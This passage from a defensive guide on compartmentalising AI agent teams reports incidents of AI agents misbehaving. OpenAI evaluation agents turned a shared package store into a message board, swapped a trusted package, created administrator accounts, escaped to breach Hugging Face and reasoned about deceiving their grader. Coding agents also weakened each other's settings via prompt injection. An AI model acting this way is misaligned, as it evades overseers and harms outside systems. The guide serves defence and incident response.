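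These measures deal mainly with outbound internet traffic. They might have revealed the message board but wouldn't have removed it, because agents could post with the permissions they needed to install software. Removing it requires giving each team its own copy of the package store, or giving all teams a fixed set of packages that no worker can add to. Separate copies lose some of the efficiency of a shared cache, but the loss is small for two coding workers. With tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI had, a fixed set is more practical, provided no agent can see what the others have requested.

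A shared store can also spread altered software. Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted item in OpenAI's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. At the wholesaler, a swapped package could carry an attacker's program from one coding worker to every other worker that installs the package. The firm can prevent this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved package outside the store and checking each package against its fingerprint before installation.

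### Shared credentials and search indexes

Engineers often share a credential because asking for a second one takes time. As the wholesaler's figures showed, one shared login can remove the whole benefit of sealing a team. It also makes an attack harder to investigate, because the log records only the account's name, not which user acted. If the firm cancels the login, every worker that depends on it stops, which gives people a reason to delay cancelling it.

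A credential can also connect a team to strangers. The 14 Hugging Face tokens belonged to users who had no part in OpenAI's tests and had somehow exposed them online. Giving each worker its own login doesn't stop it from using a credential it finds. A proxy that replaces whatever key the worker supplies, as in the wholesaler's rule for its model provider, prevents this at the destinations it covers. The firm should also search its code and public files for its own keys.

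A search index connects separate teams when the program that builds it can read files that the agents searching it cannot. Suppose the wholesaler indexes all its documents together. An agent preparing a quotation for one supermarket chain might search for "discount" and get a passage from the other chain's confidential terms. The file system's log would show nothing unusual, because the agent never opened the forbidden file.

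Planted text can travel the same way. An invoice with hidden instructions enters the index, and weeks later a passage from it appears in the results of a worker that never handles invoices. As with poisoned memory, deleting the invoice doesn't remove any copy in the index.

The safest way to fix a shared search index is to replace it with a separate index for each team, built from that team's own documents. Adding a permission check to the existing index is easier, and limits each worker's results to files it is allowed to open. The check protects confidential documents but is less effective against planted instructions, because the worker may be allowed to read the document that contains them.

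### Coding agents that share a folder

Developers sometimes run two coding agents on the same project, for example so that one can review the other's work. Each agent's settings and standing instructions are stored in the project folder, and the agent loads them when it starts. The other agent can often change those files because its job is to edit files in the project.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed how one coding agent can compromise another. A prompt injection took over GitHub Copilot and made it change Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next used Claude Code, it loaded the changes and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings too. Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, noted that well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings, but that the weakness returned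 when several agents worked on the same system.

*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) found that the weakness still existed between Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own protections but was willing to weaken the other's. They tended to become suspicious only when they could see the whole plan in one place. Codex's sandbox didn't prevent it from changing Claude Code's settings, because the sandbox protected Codex's own settings but left most of the project open, including Claude Code's settings.

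Vendors have fixed only part of this. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, judged that the flaw Embrace The Red demonstrated wasn't severe enough to need an immediate fix. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists files and folders that Claude Code can't normally change without approval from a person or a second model. The list covers Claude Code's own settings and the folder where Copilot keeps many of its settings, but not Codex's folder. One mode of Claude Code turns this protection off. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's own settings folder as read-only but doesn't mention Claude Code's.

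A more promising fix is for each agent to distrust the settings it finds in a project. Anthropic states that Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would make it start with all permission checks off. This works no matter which agent edited the file. The documentation describes how the products should behave, but only a new test would show whether the attack still works.

Administrators can also store the important settings outside the project, where files inside the project can't override them. Kaplan notes that both Claude Code and Codex support this, but somebody has to set it up correctly for each agent. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* suggests a separate working copy of the code for each set of simultaneous changes. It also warns that commands and other tools could still change sensitive files even when edits to them require approval.

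The wholesaler could give its two coding workers separate copies of the code and put their settings in the fixed image from which each task starts. A harmful settings file could still pass from one worker to the other when somebody merges the copies, so the firm should reject any merge that includes one.

### Channels, logs and people

Agents that read the same chat channel are connected even if no one has given them access to each other's files. The phishing prompt that Anthropic's staff posted in Slack could have spread this way. They added a canary string, which could have revealed the spread but not prevented it. Anthropic concluded that the tools people use to investigate an attack can also be attacked. The wholesaler could discuss suspicious text in a channel that no agent can read, and let each agent read only the channels its job requires.

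Logs create a similar problem, because the gate between the wholesaler's teams records even the messages it rejects. Suppose the gate starts rejecting genuine invoices, and the firm asks a coding worker to find out why. The log also contains a rejected report with an attacker's instructions in an extra field, so the coding team's worker reads instructions that the gate kept from the payments team. To avoid this, the log that agents can read should contain only the time, the sender and a code for the reason for rejection. The full message can go into a separate store that only staff can open.

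Private data can also leak through logs. If a records worker's program crashes and writes a customer's details into an error report, any person or agent investigating the crash can read them.

People carry text between teams because the approved route is slow or too limited. A clerk might paste an awkward complaint into a payments worker's chat and ask, "Can you sort this out?" The complaint then bypasses the gate and arrives without the label that marks it as outside text. The worker may treat any instructions in it as the clerk's own, much as Claude did with the phishing prompt.

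Training can make clerks more careful, but they will probably still copy text if copying is much quicker. The firm could add a button to the clerk's screen that sends the complaint's reference number and a category through the gate. The payments workers could also accept jobs only through a form with fixed fields and nowhere to paste a letter. They would then be less helpful with unusual requests, and clerks would have to handle more of those alone.

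### Exceptions that nobody withdraws

Suppose the gate between the records and replies teams fails during the busiest week of the year. An engineer lets the two teams communicate directly so that customers still get answers, then repairs the gate a few days later. Removing the direct connection might break something, and nobody complains while it works, so it stays in place even though the plan still shows the two teams as sealed.

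An approval can also become outdated because the tool it covers has changed. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and lock its version, while the operator of a remote tool can change its behavior at any time after the company approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests trying them first on fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little harm. That test can't reveal later changes, so the wholesaler would have to repeat it.

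Exceptions should therefore end automatically. Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* recommends granting automatic approvals for a single session instead of a whole project or user, which limits how long the extra trust lasts. The same applies to access tokens. During the OpenAI incident, the package store issued agents tokens valid for a year. The agents later tried and failed to turn these into administrator access, but such long-lived tokens could remain useful to an attacker long after the job they were meant for.

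A connection between teams usually has to last longer than one session. The wholesaler could assign an owner to the engineer's direct connection and have the network block it after three days, even if nobody remembers why it exists. If the gate still isn't working by then, some customers might wait longer for a reply. If the teams regularly need data that the gate doesn't carry, the wholesaler should add a field to the gate's schema instead of renewing the direct connection.

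## Testing the boundaries and cutting off a compromised team

A simple test would find the engineer's forgotten connection between the records and replies teams, which doesn't appear on the wholesaler's plan. A program in the replies team's sandbox tries to contact a records worker directly, and the attempt succeeds when it should fail. A full boundary test attempts forbidden reads, connections and messages from inside a compartment, then compares the results with the written policy.

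### Testing a compartment from inside

The test should run with the same image, login and network rules as a real worker. An ordinary script should try the forbidden actions, because a language model might refuse to open a forbidden file, and the firm still wouldn't know whether the sandbox would have blocked it.

The wholesaler could turn its policy for the replies team into a list like this.

| Attempt | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
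|---|---|---|
| Read the status of the task's own order | Succeeds | The policy is too strict, or the test is broken |
| Read the status of another order | The proxy refuses | The rule ignores the order number |
| Open an unlisted website, through the proxy and directly | Both attempts fail | The allowlist is too loose, or programs can bypass the proxy |
| Look up an outside domain name | No answer | Data can leave in name lookups |
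| Open a decoy file in the payments team's storage | File not found | The two teams share storage |
| Contact a records worker directly | No connection | The teams have an unplanned path between them |

A sandbox test needs to include some connections that should succeed. Otherwise, a network outage could block every forbidden connection and make the sandbox look secure. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, pairs a request to an approved proxy with a request to a site that isn't approved. It also includes a check that the sandbox can't reach the cloud provider's metadata address, where programs on a rented machine can often obtain that machine's login details.

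The firm should also compare the results with the proxy's log. NVIDIA's OpenShell records the destination, port, program and reason for each connection it blocks. If an attempt failed but the log shows no refusal, something other than the proxy may have stopped it, such as a fault at the website.

These tests need repeating after each change to a tool, credential or allowlist. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A single option in GitLab's agent platform can also add more than 150 recommended domains, including code-hosting sites and Amazon's file storage. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that an agent could use them to send data out. If the administrator permits it, a project can switch the option on in its own configuration file. A nightly test would catch such changes even if nobody reported them.

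A script finds only the failures its author thought of. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for other failures, and wants this testing to become continuous. But InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, during security evaluations, reached the internet and broke into real systems. The wholesaler could therefore run the script on its live system and run an attacking agent only on a separate copy, with invented data and logins that work nowhere else.

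### When a sandbox fails to start

A boundary can also fail because the software that enforces it didn't start. GitLab runs its agents' jobs inside a sandbox program from Anthropic, which must be present in the job's software image and have permission to create the sandbox. If either condition isn't met, GitLab by default runs the job anyway and logs a warning. The administrator's network rules then have no effect, and the job can reach anything its host can. This can happen when a project uses its own image without the sandbox program.

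A control fails open if work continues when the control breaks, and fails closed if the work stops. GitLab chose to fail open so that jobs would keep running. This is convenient, but few people read the log of a job that succeeded, so an administrator could maintain an allowlist without noticing that some jobs never used it.

GitLab now has a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes jobs fail with an error instead of running without the sandbox. Individual projects can't turn it off, but a project with its own image or set-up script can still defeat it. The setting checks for a command with the sandbox program's name, and such a project controls which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, it suggests a firewall on the host, which works whether or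 not the sandbox starts.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because all six teams stop if the wholesaler's proxy crashes, and an attacker who can crash it can halt the business. It is still clearly the better choice for payments, since a late payment costs less than a false one. Customer replies are more urgent, but clerks can write the important ones by hand until the proxy works again. The firm should also test that the system fails closed, by stopping the proxy or removing the sandbox program from a test image and confirming that no job runs.

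### Published scores for sandboxes

A buyer can't run all these tests on every product, so a common scoring system would be useful. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which George Fahmy published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, on the scale the TechRadar article describes, and a score from 0 to 3 for how fine-grained its rules can be.

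The separate scores show weaknesses that a single grade would hide. E2B, a hosted sandbox built on Firecracker, scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read the secrets stored in its environment. Fahmy thinks the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which he calls a false sense of security. The IBM and Amazon cases support him.

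His method for combining products is less convincing. It takes the higher score at each layer, so adding a product called Warden raises E2B's credential score from 1 to 2. That assumes Warden covers everything E2B runs and that neither product opens a way around the other. OpenAI's package store shows how a useful component can open a way around other controls.

Fahmy has an interest in the result as founder and chief executive of Stakpak, which makes Warden. Warden scores only 2 for strength at most layers and 0 for resource limits, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The TechRadar article promoting the taxonomy is by the head of Coder, which has its own tool for controlling outbound traffic, httpjail. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* lists httpjail among similar products.

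A bigger problem is that nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from documentation instead of hands-on tests, according to TechRadar. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, describes such scores as preliminary and no substitute for a security audit. It also gives microVMs the top score for isolation because, it says, the attack surface "doesn't exist inside the sandbox", but the host crash in Trail of Bits' Firecracker test suggests that part of the attack surface is still there.

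A sandbox could be scored accurately, meet the taxonomy's standard for dealing with data theft, and still leak files. The standard requires a score of at least 2 for each of the file, network and credential layers. Claude Cowork's original design would probably have passed, since it limited the shared folders, filtered destinations and kept the user's credentials outside the VM. PromptArmor still got files out through an approved domain in a demonstration.

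The wholesaler could use the seven layers as a list of questions for vendors, then test the product it prefers. The taxonomy includes a program for checking a running sandbox. But the Coder executive points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the logging score doesn't account for how quickly a warning reaches a person.

### What to watch

Some signs of a compromise are visible from outside the worker, at the proxy, the gates and the shared services.

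| Signal | Example at the wholesaler | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | The replies worker tries an unknown server | An update changed a tool's address |
| Unusual traffic to a shared service | A coding worker requests hundreds of packages that don't exist | A spelling mistake in a build file |
| Marker string outside its team | An invented customer's name appears in an outgoing message | A clerk used the record for training |
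| One identity in two teams | A payments login arrives from the coding team's sandbox | An engineer copied a settings file |

A sequence of events is often more informative than any single event. InfoQ lists repeated failures followed by a different approach as a useful signal, along with unexpected commands and attempts to get credentials. A worker that is refused once and reports it is probably doing its job. If it then tries three other routes, someone should check what it has been reading.

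A marker string is text that should not need to leave its compartment, such as the canary string Anthropic added to its Slack discussion. The wholesaler could add an invented customer with a unique name to its database and have the gates and the egress proxy search for that name. No genuine order involves this customer, so false alarms should be rare. Using a different marker in each team's data would also show where a leak began.

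The search fails if the worker changes the text first. During the July attack, agents encrypted a private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it. A decoy password can catch some thefts of this kind, however it left the firm, but the alarm goes off only if someone tries to log in with it. OpenAI is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", to its research systems.

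Monitoring how identities are used only works if each worker has its own. Unusual requests to the system that manages logins and permissions triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July. At the wholesaler, a payments login used in the wrong sandbox would stand out immediately, but if all six teams shared one login, it could appear in any sandbox without arousing suspicion.

OpenAI also uses models to monitor its agents' actions and the reasoning they write down as they work. The July agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the evaluation's grader, so this monitoring can give an early warning. Written reasoning is still weaker evidence than a network record, because an injected worker may treat the attacker's instructions as part of its job.

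### What a sealed sandbox hides

Isolation makes some of this monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs and files on their computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic explains that this software couldn't inspect the programs running inside Cowork's VM, because the whole VM looked like a single process from the host.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this "is not the same as live monitoring". The delay could matter a great deal. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one container to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A firm that collected its logs once a day might not have seen the first step until the agents already had that access.

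A monitoring program inside the VM would restore some visibility, but an attacker who controls the VM's kernel could switch it off or feed it false information. The wholesaler should therefore get its live alarms mainly from the proxy and the gates, which sit outside every sandbox and can detect whatever crosses the boundary. Unlike them, a monitor inside the sandbox could show a worker quietly altering files in its own folder, so it is worth having as a second source if it sends each event out immediately and its login can't change or delete what it has sent.

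### The alert of 27 June

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment, in which a program tries many network addresses to find out which services respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

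Agents, by then administrators of the store, then ran their own commands on it until it crashed. OpenAI did not open a security incident until 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had also seen the message board and the forbidden internet access a month before the alert. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

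The responders had correctly identified what was happening, and the activity was outside the task, but they had no rule that made this a reason to stop. The decision not to stop may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a test of hacking skills will naturally set off hacking alarms.

Stopping the evaluation might not by itself have prevented the July attack, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But it would have given the investigators eight more days to work out why the message board mattered.

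OpenAI has since written such a rule. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page. It plans to define who can decide to pause or restart the work and which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

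The wholesaler needs a shorter version. A marker string found outside its team, or a login from the wrong sandbox, could pause the team automatically. Someone could check a single refused connection later, but repeated refusals at different destinations would pause the worker. Anyone on duty should be able to pause a team, but a restart should need a manager's approval. Some pauses will be unnecessary, but half an hour without automatic replies does little harm.

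### Cutting off a team

Suppose the invented customer's name appears in a message from a records worker. The firm should respond in this order:

1. Stop the worker.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Close the team's gates.
4. Preserve the logs.
5. Check memory and files before restarting.

The firm should use controls outside the sandbox to suspend the worker rather than delete it, because deletion would destroy evidence. It should also stop the other two records workers, since they run on the same model and may have read the same planted text. To do this, the firm needs an up-to-date list of what is running. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the family of models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

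An attacker can keep using copied credentials after the worker is stopped, so the firm should revoke the worker's credentials within minutes of stopping it. The firm also has to revoke any logins the worker created. OpenAI, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. If the worker could have reached a key that signs logins, the firm must replace that key too, or the attacker can keep issuing new logins after the old ones are cancelled.

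The gates should close in both directions, and the proxy should refuse all the team's outbound traffic. The firm should then use the gate log to find everything the team has sent since the earliest time the compromise could have begun, and hold any work that relied on it. A single prepared script can carry out the first three steps, and the firm should practise using it, because people forget things under pressure.

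Next, the firm copies the suspended sandbox, the team's memory and the logs to storage that no agent can reach. It also has to switch off any routine that erases old files. Preserved files helped OpenAI work out what had happened. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident.

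The last step takes longest. Before restoring the team's memory, a person should read each note in case it contains an injection. Files can be just as dangerous. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could leave a malicious program named "python" in a folder where the system looks for commands, and a later task would run it. Starting from the fixed image is safer than cleaning the old sandbox, but the firm still has to check any folders and caches that the image doesn't replace.

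Before the team restarts, the firm should find out how the text got in and which path the data took, add both to the boundary tests, and run the whole set again. Testing only the known fault isn't enough, as OpenAI's restart in July showed. The wholesaler could bring back one records worker first, with a clerk reading its messages, and reopen the gates to the other two after a few days without incident.
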